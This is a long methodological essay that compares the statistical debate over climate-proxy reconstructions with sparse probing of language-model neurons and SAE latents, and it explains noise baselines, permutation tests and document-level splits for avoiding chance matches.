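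### Whether matched noise contains climate signal

McIntyre and McKitrick's 2005 test had also used noise with the same autocorrelation (correlation between a series and its own past values) as real proxies. Ammann and Wahl (2007), in *The importance of the geophysical context in statistical evaluations of climate reconstruction*, objected that this noise contains information about the climate. Tree-ring series may be smooth partly because temperature is smooth. If so, noise that copies their smoothness also copies a property of the climate, which makes the baseline too high, and reconstructions with real skill would fail to beat it.

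In reply, McIntyre and McKitrick argued that no slow climate signal dominates the proxies, because the proxies' slow movements don't look alike. But the series would also look different if they shared a faint signal hidden by large individual fluctuations. McShane and Wyner accepted that the high baseline makes real signals harder to detect, but they defended it. They argued that smooth noise can follow temperature over short periods only because the temperature record is also smooth, and that doing the same should not count in a proxy's favor.

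Neither side's claim is wrong, because they concern different things. The matched noise is generated using one number from each proxy and no dates, so it contains no information about which years were warm. At most it reflects how slowly temperature tends to change. A proxy that predicts better than this noise contains some information about when temperatures rose and fell. If a proxy only does as well as the noise, it may still contain some of this information, but too little to detect in a 30-year block.

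It is possible to beat the high baseline. Wahl and Ammann (2011) complained that McShane and Wyner had left out a relevant result from the 2007 paper. In that paper, Wahl and Ammann had compared the 12 segments of Mann's 1998 reconstruction with noise that had the full autocorrelation of the proxies. They considered this baseline "overly conservative", but ten of the segments still beat it at the 95% level, and the other two reached 89% and 94%. Because that reconstruction used different data and a different method, this doesn't contradict McShane and Wyner's result, but it does show that the noise alone can't explain it.

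### Many weak proxies

Several critics blamed the Lasso. Craigmile and Rajaratnam (2011) explain that it works well when a few candidates have large coefficients and the rest have coefficients of zero. If many candidates each have a small coefficient, the Lasso may set most of those coefficients to zero even though the candidates are informative together. It also cannot select more candidates than there are observations, so here it can select at most 119 of the 1,138 proxies.

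*Spurious predictions with random time series* (Tingley, 2011) used artificial data to compare the Lasso with a simpler method that averages all the proxies and uses the average as the only predictor. The target was a steady rise over 149 years plus AR(1) noise. Each of the 1,138 artificial proxies was the target plus independent white noise, so every proxy contained the signal. When the signal's standard deviation was a quarter of the noise's, the Lasso's hold-out error was about 7.5 times that of averaging.

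At that noise level, each artificial proxy has a correlation of about 0.24 with the target, which is lower than the 0.33 that the best of 1,138 pure noise sequences would reach. But averaging all 1,138 proxies divides their noise by √1138, or about 34, which reduces it from four times the size of the signal to 12% of it. The average then has a correlation of 0.99 with the target. If a method could average only 119 of the proxies, the remaining noise would be 37% of the signal. The Lasso does even worse, because it gives the proxies unequal weights that depend partly on chance patterns in their noise during the training years.

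Tingley also ran the Lasso on random walks, which gave smaller errors than the noisier of his artificial proxies. This reproduced McShane and Wyner's main result, even though he had constructed every artificial proxy to be informative about temperature.

However, he fixed the Lasso penalty at 0.05 times the smallest λ that sets every coefficient to zero, a penalty small enough to allow a great deal of overfitting. McShane and Wyner (2011), in *Rejoinder*, reran the simulation with λ chosen by cross-validation, as in their original study, and reported that this halved the Lasso's error. If that applies to the case above, the Lasso's error would still be nearly four times that of averaging.

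They also argued that the simulation was unfair because the target is almost a straight line and all the artificial proxies respond to it equally strongly, which is the ideal case for a simple average. When they gave each proxy a random response to temperature, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, the Lasso's error was less than a fifth of averaging's error at the lowest noise level. But about 37% of the proxies in that version respond to warming in the opposite direction from the rest, so averaging does badly because their responses cancel the others. Real proxies probably lie somewhere between these extremes, so neither simulation shows how badly the Lasso did on the real data.

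### Degraded thermometers

In a more realistic test, Smerdon (2011) added noise to 283 local temperature records, each from a different map cell, to match the number of cells that contained proxies. In the version meant to resemble an average proxy, slightly smooth noise made up 86% of the variance. He then repeated McShane and Wyner's procedure on all 120 blocks. The noisy temperature records performed about as well as the real proxies or worse, and they also performed worse than matched noise and random walks. The procedure had therefore failed to detect a temperature signal that was known to be present.

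The signal was also strong enough to be useful. Smerdon averaged the degraded records from the Northern Hemisphere, weighted by area, and the average had a correlation of 0.73 with the hemisphere's temperature. McShane and Wyner objected that this figure comes from the training years, where the Lasso fits even better. The objection is weak because the weights in Smerdon's average depend only on geography, which leaves little opportunity to overfit. The Lasso searches for the records that match best, so its close fit in training might be mostly luck.

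The reruns in their rejoinder show how much the result depends on the method. When a geographically weighted average replaced the Lasso, the degraded thermometers predicted temperature better than the noise did, and so did the real proxies on average over all the blocks. This is presumably because the weights are fixed, and a fixed-weight average of many independent noise series is close to a flat line, however smooth the series are. But with the real proxies, the averaging method did no better than the training average, and its errors were larger than the Lasso's. The real proxies' advantage over the smoother kinds of noise was also not statistically significant on individual blocks.

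McShane and Wyner then made some candidates excellent and others worthless by leaving Smerdon's local temperatures clean and adding separate columns of pure noise. The Lasso now beat the noise baselines every time. They conceded that the Lasso may lack power when the candidates all respond alike and are very noisy, but maintained that most of the difficulty came from the data. Davis and Liu (2011) had observed that the temperature record consists of only three or four distinct stretches: roughly flat until 1920, rising slightly until 1970, and rising sharply after that. McShane and Wyner argued that any method will struggle to distinguish weak proxies from smooth noise when there are so few independent changes to predict. They also reran the tests with other regression methods, 60-year blocks and blocks at the ends of the record, and they report that their conclusions held.

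Schmidt and colleagues used two climate simulations, in which the true temperature of every year is known. They sampled each simulation at 59 or 104 locations, added noise similar to that in real proxies, and reconstructed the past millennium. The Lasso seriously underestimated the temperature changes, while a method that Mann's group had used did much better. Schmidt and colleagues argued that the failure of a bad method doesn't show that every method will fail. McShane and Wyner found an error in how this comparison centred some of the predictions. Correcting it lowered the errors of the affected methods by 15 to 20% and made the gaps between methods much smaller. They also found that the simulated temperatures were smoother than the real ones, so a ranking of methods on the simulations may not hold for real data.

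### Similar errors and different pasts

Even a reconstruction that passes a hold-out test may be wrong about the distant past. McShane and Wyner fitted 27 models to the 93 proxies that reach back a thousand years. The models had similar errors on the 30-year blocks but gave very different histories. With one principal component, temperatures stay fairly level for centuries and then rise steeply in the twentieth century, the "hockey stick" shape made famous by Mann's reconstruction. With ten components, the estimates get warmer the further back they go. A third model gives a warm medieval period followed by a cold period.

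According to McIntyre and McKitrick, the first component mostly reflects a group of bristlecone pine records with a strong common pattern, and adding components reduces the weight of those records. The 149 years of thermometer data don't show which weighting is right. The hold-out error was also not a sensitive measure, since several of the regressions on principal components did about as well as a flat line.

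Schmidt and colleagues objected that 36 of the 95 long proxies in the database were tree-ring records that Mann's group had excluded because they came from too few trees, and that four more were lake sediments with possible contamination. Without these 40, and with four principal components, the reconstruction came close to Mann's. McShane and Wyner replied that switching to the smaller set changed each model's reconstruction much less than switching between models did. The models therefore still disagree, although there may be scientific reasons, apart from hold-out error, to prefer some of them.

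### What losing to noise can mean

Noise baselines were already routine in climate research. According to McIntyre and McKitrick, researchers usually compute a statistic called RE, which compares a reconstruction's error on held-out data with the error from predicting the training average. They require RE to exceed 95% or 99% of the values they get from noise. The dispute was over which noise to use. At least one later study, *Comparative performance of paleoclimate field and index reconstructions derived from climate proxies* (2012), used the stricter kind, which has the proxies' full autocorrelation. It compared reconstructions for western North America with ones made from this noise, and estimated a distribution of scores for each.

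Candidates can fail to beat noise even when they contain a usable signal, because an unsuitable selector can miss it, as Smerdon's experiment shows. The failure alone therefore can't establish that the signal is absent, or even McShane and Wyner's milder suggestion that the proxies might register an ice age but not the small changes from one year to the next. Researchers can check the selector by adding a signal of plausible strength to the pool and repeating the test. If the procedure still can't beat noise, its original failure is weak evidence about the candidates.

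Noise may also score well because the held-out data are not independent of the training data. To check, researchers can predict the held-out values without any candidates, for instance by interpolating across the gap. If this predicts them as well as the noise does, the noise scores well because the target is smooth, and the useful test is whether the candidates improve on interpolation.

Testing a sparse probe on whole, unrelated passages avoids the problem of interpolation, but the probe can still miss a signal spread across many latents. Suppose each of 10,000 latents has a correlation of only 0.02 with whether a passage is in French, and the latents are otherwise independent and normally distributed. A probe that averages ten of them would classify about 52.5% of new passages correctly, which is hard to distinguish from chance with a few hundred test passages. A probe that averages all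 10,000 would classify about 98% correctly.

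## How sparse probes choose neurons and latents

A probe with k units can miss a concept because the model spreads it over more than k units, or because the selection algorithm picks the wrong ones. Trying every set of k units would solve the second problem, but there are far too many sets to try. One layer of the largest model that Gurnee and colleagues studied has 16,384 neurons, which can form about 10²⁹ sets of eight. They therefore compared several fast approximations with an exact search over a much smaller pool of neurons.

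### Ranking neurons one at a time

The simplest method compares each neuron's average activation in the two classes. If P is the set of French passages and N the set of other passages, neuron j gets the score

sⱼ = | (1/|P|) Σ_{i in P} xᵢⱼ − (1/|N|) Σ_{i in N} xᵢⱼ |

and the probe uses the k neurons with the highest scores. This score takes no account of a neuron's spread, so a neuron with large, erratic activations can score highly by chance. The F-statistic corrects for this by dividing the variance between the classes by the variance within them. For two classes,

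F = (n − 2) r²/(1 − r²)

so ranking by F is the same as ranking by the size of the correlation r, and the earlier formula for the best of p noise sequences applies directly.

A third score, mutual information, measures how much a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the label. Unlike r, it can detect a neuron that takes intermediate values on French and very high or very low values on everything else. But a one-neuron probe can't make much use of such a neuron because it has only one cut-off.

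### Choosing neurons together

These scores don't account for overlap between neurons. If ten neurons fire on the same French words, all ten may rank highly, although the second adds little to the first. One remedy is to fit a classifier to all the neurons at once with an L1 (Lasso) penalty, then rank the neurons by the size of their coefficients.

Adaptive thresholding selects neurons in stages. It fits a penalised classifier to a large set of neurons, drops those with the smallest coefficients, refits on the rest, and repeats until one neuron remains. A single run therefore gives a probe at each size along the way. Gurnee and colleagues used it to go from 256 neurons to one.

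Their exact method, optimal sparse probing, minimises

Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w · xᵢ + b)) + c Σ wⱼ²

over all weights w with at most k nonzero entries, where yᵢ is 1 for French and −1 otherwise. The first term penalises passages that lie on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The solver keeps a lower bound on what the untried sets could achieve, and stops when none of them could beat the best set so far.

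This guarantee is limited in three ways. To make the search feasible, Gurnee and colleagues first kept only the 50 neurons with the largest mean differences, which could exclude a neuron that is useful only in combination with others. They also stopped each search after 60 seconds, and the larger searches often ran out of time. Finally, the solution is optimal only on the training data, where a more thorough search also finds combinations of neurons that fit the noise better.

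The other methods started from the 1,024 neurons with the largest differences in mean activation between classes. This filter uses the labels, so it is part of the search, and a null baseline has to repeat it on the full layer.

### How well the methods did

Gurnee and colleagues scored the probes by F1 on held-out data. F1 combines precision, the share of passages labelled French by the probe that really are French, with recall, the share of French passages that the probe finds:

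F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives averages over models and concepts, using the best layer in each case.

| Selection method | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 8 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 32 |
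| L1 coefficients | 0.818 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53 |

The choice of method hardly matters when a probe uses a single neuron. When it uses eight, methods that choose the neurons together perform slightly better, presumably because the simple rankings pick neurons that carry overlapping information.

The random neurons' score is more surprising. A probe with no information gets its highest F1 by labelling everything positive, which would average about 0.33 given the class sizes in these datasets. A single random neuron achieved 0.573. So a neuron can easily beat chance without any special connection to the concept, although the filter explains part of the gap if the random neurons also came from the filtered 1,024.

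The scores are also slightly too high, because Gurnee and colleagues chose the best layer by its held-out score. If 32 layers were equally good and their scores varied independently by one percentage point, the best would score about two points above the average. This difference is much too small to explain a 26-point gap between selected and random neurons.

### Checks on the selected neurons

Gurnee and colleagues also compared neurons with random directions in two ways. In one, which used phrases such as "social security", they multiplied the activations in early layers by a random square matrix to get as many random directions as there were neurons. From each pool, they took the 100 candidates with the largest mean differences, fitted a one-unit probe to each, and compared the top 50 on held-out data. The neurons did better than the average of five random pools. This is evidence that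 the neurons are privileged, because the random directions were selected in the same way from equally large pools.

The other comparison covered all the concepts, and its baseline was a probe on k random directions with no selection. The sparse probe used k neurons selected from a whole layer, so part of its advantage came from the selection.

A probe can also score well on held-out data because the test is easy. The negative examples for "social security" were phrases that shared one of its two words. Many neurons separated "social security" from these phrases almost perfectly, but on more varied text they also fired on unrelated phrases. Another neuron had an F1 above 0.95 for scientific paper titles, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest came from section headings, which were so rare among the randomly sampled negatives that they barely affected the score.

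Some concepts had no good sparse probe. Gurnee and colleagues looked for a neuron that detects false statements, but accuracy kept improving until the probe had about 1,024 neurons, at which point accuracy was 90%. They suspect that even this probe detected something like surprise at an unexpected ending. They also found neurons that predicted a person's gender or occupation, but deleting these neurons one at a time had very little effect on the model's answers.

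### Sparse probes on SAE latents

The same procedure works on latents. Kantamneni and colleagues ran each text through Google's Gemma-2-9B and passed the last token's activations through an SAE. They kept the k latents with the largest mean differences and fitted an L1-penalized logistic regression (a classifier that turns a weighted sum into a probability) to them. They mostly set k to 16 or 128 and used SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 or a million latents. Other researchers rank latents similarly. *MaxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is r for two yes-or-no variables.

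Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether probes work better on latents than on raw activations. Their 113 yes-or-no classification tasks included predicting whether a headline ran on the front page and whether a person plays basketball. They compared the latent probes with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression on all the activations and a small neural network. They measured AUC, the probability that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

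For each task, the researchers chose the method with the best validation score and then measured its score on the test set. They did this once with only the ordinary methods and once with SAE probes added. With up to 1,024 training examples and no special difficulties, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. Adding an option can lower the test score only if the method that does best on validation data is sometimes worse on the test set, so at least some of those 14 wins were probably luck.

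They then tried four harder conditions, in which a small set of meaningful units might be an advantage:

- **Scarce data:** between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- **Class imbalance:** between 5% and 95% positive examples.
- **Label noise:** up to half of the training labels flipped.
- **Covariate shift:** test examples that differ from the training examples, for instance in language.

Adding SAE probes did not meaningfully improve results on average when data were scarce or imbalanced. Under label noise and covariate shift, the validation data no longer resemble the test data, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe did no better under label noise and often did worse under covariate shift.

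One reason sparse probes do worse on shifted data is that latents can be narrower than the concept. A latent for the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 after translation into French, and it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether the probes relied on irrelevant latents, using a language model to rank the latents' descriptions by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, much less than the drop caused by the shift.

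These results conflict with an earlier report on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, which found that classifiers on SAE latents could compete with classifiers on raw activations at detecting harmful prompts about bioweapons. That study took each latent's maximum over all the tokens in a prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, SAE probes beat ordinary last-token probes on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. The figure fell to 8.7% when they also gave the ordinary methods a good way of combining tokens, so more than half of the apparent wins depended on a weak baseline.

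The study's design slightly favored SAEs because it used test scores to decide which SAEs to include, which makes the negative result more convincing. However, the result is about prediction. A latent can be the best single unit for a concept even if a classifier with access to every activation predicts the concept better.

### How the search differs from climate reconstruction

A probe usually has more candidates to choose from than a set of 1,138 proxies, which makes chance matches more likely. With 119 observations, choosing from a million latents instead would raise the highest correlation that noise produces from 0.33 to 0.46.

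Extra examples easily make up for this. The best of a million noise latents has a correlation of 0.33 again with about 232 independent examples, and 0.16 with 1,024. Climate scientists can't obtain more years of thermometer readings, but researchers can collect more text for most concepts. Rare behaviours are an exception because examples are scarce. With only 20, the best of a million noise latents would have a correlation of about 0.89 and a training accuracy of about 97%.

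Researchers can also avoid the smoothness that let random walks predict temperature by sampling unrelated passages. This makes chance matches less likely, but only if the passages are in fact unrelated. As precautions, Gurnee and colleagues allowed each name at most three times in a dataset about people and skipped the first 50 tokens of source-code files, where standard licence text often appears.

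Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't use the probe's labels, so it can't fit the latents to chance patterns in those labels. But researchers can train as many SAEs as they like, and each additional SAE, layer or setting they try adds candidates for the probe to choose from, which raises the risk that one matches the labels by chance.

A more important difference is that every neuron and latent is computed from the text. Climate statisticians worried that their proxies might contain almost no information about temperature, but activations contain a great deal of information about the text, and probes can easily recover much of it even from random neurons. Many of the misleading matches a probe finds are therefore real associations that would also hold in new data, so testing on held-out data won't remove them. Comparing the selected units with random directions is more informative.

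Latents often overlap, which makes chance matches less likely, but SAEs can split a concept among several latents, which makes each real match weaker. Suppose ten latents each fire on a different tenth of the French passages and on nothing else. Together they identify French perfectly, but if half the passages are French, each latent has a correlation of 0.23 with the label. With 500 examples, the best of a million noise latents would correlate with the label equally well. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may split concepts among neurons too, with separate neurons for abbreviations, shouting and constants in code instead of one for capital letters.

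The researcher decides what counts as French and which texts to contrast it with, whereas temperature is measured. Trying many labels, or revising a definition until some unit fits, makes chance matches more likely. Labels can also be wrong. In a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences that Kantamneni and colleagues examined, the majority vote of three language models disagreed with about 25% of the labels. Random label errors weaken real matches but don't make chance matches closer. If half of the examples are positive and a fraction e of the labels are flipped at random, every real correlation is multiplied by 1 − 2e, so a 25% error rate halves it.

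A label can also correlate with something irrelevant in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUC of 0.82, although it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts in the dataset more often ended with a full stop, and the human texts with a space. This match wasn't due to chance, so a fresh sample from the same dataset would have confirmed it.

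Neither field has an independent list of the right answers, which makes chance matches harder to recognise, though it doesn't change how often they occur. Climate scientists can at least test a method on simulated climates in which they know every temperature. In a language model, even detailed inspection of a neuron can be inconclusive. Gurnee and colleagues' French neuron also fires on French names in English text, and whether that is an error depends on what the neuron is supposed to represent.

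### Searching neurons or latents

If single neurons are understandable, researchers may not need SAEs to supply candidates for a probe. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata (2026) argues that they mostly are. In early audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues at Goodfire looked at each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. They estimate that roughly 90% of these halves have one main function and another 7% have two related functions. Cammarata thinks that much of what looked like a mixture of unrelated concepts comes from neurons branching out during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

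He presents this as a working hypothesis, and notes that the 90% depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations one includes. A technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), gives a reason to discount the weak ones. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they tested to zero in a different Qwen model, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They could also predict with 95% accuracy, from a short description, whether a neuron would fire in a passage, but this was an easy test because the comparison was with random text.

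*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) replied to both by applying the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but usually a larger number. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A neuron that is easy to describe may still be only one of very many that contribute to a prediction.

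Cammarata claims that most neurons have one meaning, but a one-neuron probe requires a single neuron that covers the whole concept. Even if every neuron had only one meaning, French could still be spread over a hundred neurons, each responding to a different kind of French text.

Some of the evidence for clean neurons concerns what they add to the model's output, while a probe measures only when they fire. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in a Llama model that adds the token "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its output has one meaning, but a probe that relied on this neuron to detect biblical text would also flag articles about password cracking.

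Chance matches give little reason to prefer neurons or latents. With 1,024 examples, the best noise match is about 0.14 for the 16,384 neurons in one layer and 0.16 for a million latents. Neurons have the advantage of being defined by the model's own computation, and using them doesn't require training an SAE. But they may not be the best units for every network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) reports that in AlexNet, an older image classifier, principal components of the activations gave more complete and more interpretable explanations than neurons.

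Researchers can also choose units without using labels. In a second article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons to detect harmful text, based on which passages activated them and what they added to the residual stream. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Because the selection didn't use the labels, it could not fit chance patterns in them, so the neurons' scores on labelled text are a fair test even though they were chosen from a large pool.

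## Noise inputs and shuffled labels as baselines

McShane and Wyner kept the temperatures and replaced the proxies with random sequences. The closest equivalent for a sparse probe is to keep the labels, replace the activations with noise and repeat the search. A researcher can also keep the activations and shuffle the labels. Any match the search finds in either case is due to chance. Shuffling is usually better because noise that resembles activations is hard to generate.

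### Noise in place of activations

In the climate tests, weak AR(1) noise was easier to beat than matched noise. Noise used to test a sparse probe must likewise share the properties of activations that affect chance matches. The simplest of these properties is scale. Choosing units by their difference in mean activation favours those with large activations, so noise with too small a spread would almost never be chosen.

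A sparse latent can seem to detect a concept by chance because it fires on so few passages. Suppose a researcher has 50 French passages, 50 others, and 73,728 noise latents that each fire on ten passages at random. About 44 of these latents will fire only on French passages. Anyone who looks only at the passages where one of them fires will see only French, although the latent misses 40 of the 50 French passages. Gaussian noise is almost never exactly zero, so a Gaussian baseline would not show how often such matches occur by chance.

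The noise also needs the correlations between units, because near-copies offer fewer separate chances of a match, and the dependence between tokens of the same document, because it shrinks the effective sample. One way to get both is to generate noise for the residual stream. For token t of document d, take

x_dt = m + L(√ρ · u_d + √(1 − ρ) · e_dt)

Here m is the mean of the real activations, and L is a matrix for which LLᵀ equals their covariance. Both u_d and e_dt are vectors of independent standard normal numbers. Each document has one u_d, while each token has its own e_dt, so ρ is the correlation between a unit's values on two tokens of the same document. Running the real SAE on this noise gives latents with realistic overlaps, and the researcher can check whether they fire about as often as they do on text.

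The details of a noise baseline can matter a great deal. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) develops a test for whether a language model saw a benchmark's questions during training. The test fits probes at each layer to separate those questions from comparable unseen ones. Braun tried it on two kinds of synthetic activations that contained no trace of memorised questions. One was plain Gaussian noise with independent layers. The other was closer to a transformer's activations, with each layer building on the one before, a few directions carrying much of the variance, and many extreme values.

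An early version of the test checked whether probe accuracy rose with depth. When a superficial difference between the two sets of questions grew by 50% through the layers, it gave false positives in 72% of runs on the plain noise and in none on the realistic noise. But accuracy on the realistic noise tended to fall with depth, so the test couldn't have detected memorisation there either.

Even well-matched noise is a weak baseline for held-out scores, because any probe built on noise scores 0.50 on average on independent new documents. Noise is still useful for judging training scores and for showing how far held-out scores differ from 0.50 by chance.

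### Shuffling the labels

Imagine the activations as a table with one row per passage and one column per latent. Reordering whole rows at random, while the labels stay in place, turns the table into noise with exactly the scale, sparsity and correlations of the real latents. Reordering the labels has the same effect and is simpler. Statisticians call this a permutation test. For a search over many latents, with one label per document, it works as follows:

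1. Run the whole analysis on the real labels and record the result, T_obs. For a one-latent probe, this can be the largest |r| between any latent and the labels.
2. Shuffle the labels among the documents, giving all tokens of a document the same new label.
3. Run the whole analysis again from the beginning, and record T_b, the largest |r| in this run, whichever latent it comes from.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B shuffled results.
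5. Compute

p = (1 + number of shuffles with T_b ≥ T_obs) / (1 + B)

If the labels are unrelated to the activations, the real labelling is one more random arrangement, so T_obs is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 results. The formula adds 1 to the numerator and denominator to count the real labelling as one of the arrangements. With unrelated labels, a p-value of 0.05 or less then occurs at most 5% of the time.

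With B shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(1 + B), or 0.01 for 99 shuffles. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) uses 99 shuffles to test selected parts of a transformer. Along with the p-value, it reports a 95% interval for the chance that a shuffle does as well as the real labels. Even if none of the 99 shuffles does as well, the interval extends to about 0.037.

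T_b is the maximum over all latents, so its 95th percentile is a single threshold for all of them. If no latent is associated with the label, the chance that any latent exceeds the threshold is about 5%. Testing each latent separately and dividing the 5% by 73,728 would require p-values below one in a million, and so more than a million shuffles, whereas a few hundred are enough for the maximum. Using the maximum also accounts for latents that are near-copies of each other, because each shuffle applies to every latent.

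The maximum works best when all candidates have comparable scores. Otherwise, a few units with large activations may determine the threshold for the rest. *SeqMaestro* (Saveliev, Kacprzyk et al., 2026) avoids this problem when searching for DNA and RNA sequence features that predict biological labels. It shuffles the labels 100,000 times, converts every feature's score in each shuffle to a p-value, and records the smallest p-value from each shuffle.

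Running this many shuffles is practical because the researcher can rank each feature's values once and then compute the scores for all shuffles with a single matrix multiplication. The same method works for correlations. With 73,728 latents, 4,000 passages and 1,000 shuffles, it takes about 3 × 10¹¹ multiplications, which a graphics processor can do in seconds. With a selection method such as the Lasso, the researcher has to refit the model for every shuffle.

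### Rerunning the search on every shuffle

A shuffled-label baseline should repeat the search for the best latent after each shuffle. Rescoring only the latent that scored best on the real labels saves time, but it can make a result weaker than typical noise look like overwhelming evidence. Suppose there are 100 passages and the best of 73,728 latents has a correlation of 0.40 with the labels. For a latent chosen in advance, only about one shuffle in 26,000 would give a correlation that strong. But if all the latents were independent Gaussian noise, about three of them would reach 0.40 on average, and about 94% of full searches would find at least one.

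In *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, Alve (2026) measured this error in a much smaller search. The setting is health research with wearable sensors, where each participant contributes many records and a researcher picks the best of several prediction methods. Alve simulated datasets of 40 participants in which the records had no relationship to the outcome, so a test at the 5% level should give a false positive in about 5% of the datasets.

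| Candidate methods | False positives, shuffling after the choice | False positives, rerunning the search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| 4 | 0.100 | 0.033 |
| 8 | 0.240 | 0.040 |

Each rate comes from 25 to 30 datasets, so 0.240 corresponds to six false positives in 25 and 0.040 to one. The individual rates are therefore rough, but their pattern matches theory. With eight independent candidates, the shortcut would produce a false positive with probability 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. The observed rate may be lower because similar methods tend to succeed and fail together. With 73,728 independent latents, a false positive would be almost certain.

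The rerun has to include every step that uses the labels. For the probes in the previous section, these steps are the filter that keeps the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean differences and the choices of layer, k and penalty. Any split that balances the classes between training and test data also uses the labels, so Alve draws new splits for every shuffle. Shuffling cannot correct for decisions that the researcher made earlier after seeing results, such as redefining "French" until some latent fitted, so correcting for those requires new data.

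Refitting the probe after each shuffle matters even when there are no candidates to choose between. Braun compared shuffling with a bootstrap, which resamples the test items but keeps the fitted probe fixed. With no memorisation present, the bootstrap gave a false positive in up to 8.7% of runs, compared with 2.0 to 2.5% for shuffling with refitting. Braun used ridge regression, whose predictions are the labels multiplied by a matrix that doesn't depend on them, so each refit takes only one matrix multiplication.

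A researcher can leave the probe unchanged and shuffle just the test labels only if all selection and fitting ended before anyone used the held-out data. Saveliev and colleagues don't use the held-out sequences until they have fixed their models, so they meet this condition. Gurnee and colleagues chose the best layer by its held-out score, so they would have to repeat that choice with the shuffled labels. Cross-validation also requires a full rerun, because each passage helps to train the probe in some rounds and to test it in another.

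### Holding out whole documents

Tokens from the same document can help a noise probe, just as the years around a gap helped smooth noise predict temperatures. Suppose a researcher has 50 documents, half of them labelled French, with 100 tokens each, and searches 73,728 noise latents. Each latent has one random value per document, shared by all 100 tokens.

If the researcher trains on 4,000 random tokens and tests on the other 1,000, practically every document will have tokens in both sets. Each test token then has the same latent values and label as the training tokens from its document, so a latent that matches the labels by chance scores as well in testing as in training. Over 50 documents, the best noise latent typically has a correlation of about 0.59 with the labels, which gives an accuracy of about 0.77. A researcher who treated the 1,000 test tokens as independent would calculate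 a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points for a worthless probe's accuracy, so 0.77 would appear to be 17 standard deviations above chance.

If the researcher holds out ten whole documents instead, the best latent's training accuracy rises slightly, to about 0.80, because 40 documents are easier to match by chance than 50, but its expected accuracy on the held-out documents is 0.50. Real latents vary within a document, but many also respond to its topic, author or format, so a random split of tokens will inflate their scores somewhat.

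*Represented but misread* (2026), which probes the residual stream of language models for information about who wrote a text, splits data in the safer way. Its cross-validation holds out whole groups of texts from the same source. When the penalty was chosen, validation data did influence how the activations were rescaled and rotated, though neither step uses labels. Repeating these steps without the validation data lowered d′, a measure of how far apart the probe puts the two classes, by only 0.03 on average.

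Splitting by document corrects the average score but doesn't make the tokens independent. With ten test documents in the example above, the score's standard deviation is 16 percentage points, however many tokens the documents contain. Every method in Alve's simulations held out whole participants, but a significance test that treated each record as independent still gave a significant result in 70 to 80% of datasets with no effect. Shuffling the labels by participant reduced this to between 2.5 and 10%.

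Shuffling labels by document can even compensate for a bad split. If the researcher reruns the token-level split on shuffled document labels, the best noise latent again scores about 0.77, so the 0.77 on the real labels no longer looks impressive. Shuffling the labels of individual tokens would hide the problem, because the shuffled scores would be close to 0.50.

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) applied the maximum statistic to a full set of SAE latents. They compared a small language model's answers to introspective questions, such as what fascinates it, with its answers to practical requests, such as a recipe for soup. Among roughly 32,000 latents, the largest difference in mean activation was 31.55, compared with an average maximum of 1.43 across 200 label shuffles.

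However, they shuffled individual answers, which came from only 40 prompts with about 100 answers each. In the extreme case where all answers to a prompt have the same activations, shuffling by prompt would make the chance differences about ten times (√100) as large. The average maximum would then be roughly 14, still less than half of the real difference, so the result probably stands.

### Shuffling within groups

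When each token has its own label, the researcher has to decide which tokens may exchange labels. In *One Mistake, Three Layers*, Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026) probed a model that predicts protein structures, to identify which amino acids line a pocket where another molecule can bind. They shuffled the labels only within each protein, so every protein kept its number of pocket positions. Shuffling across proteins would also have changed the pocket sizes, which are unrelated to what the probe is supposed to find.

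Shuffling labels within proteins has a weakness similar to that of white noise in the climate tests. It scatters the pocket positions along the protein, while real pocket positions may come in runs. If neighbouring positions also have similar activations, the shuffled scores will vary too little.

Rahimimovassagh and colleagues searched the model's 48 layers for the one where the pocket information first appears. They used the same shuffle at every layer because scores at neighbouring layers rise and fall together. Independent shuffles would have broken this link and made long streaks of high scores look rarer than they are. One rule they tested was to report the first of three consecutive layers whose scores all exceed a 5% threshold. With shuffled labels, 12 to 17% of runs met this criterion. Requiring five consecutive layers lowered the rate to between 4 and 7%.

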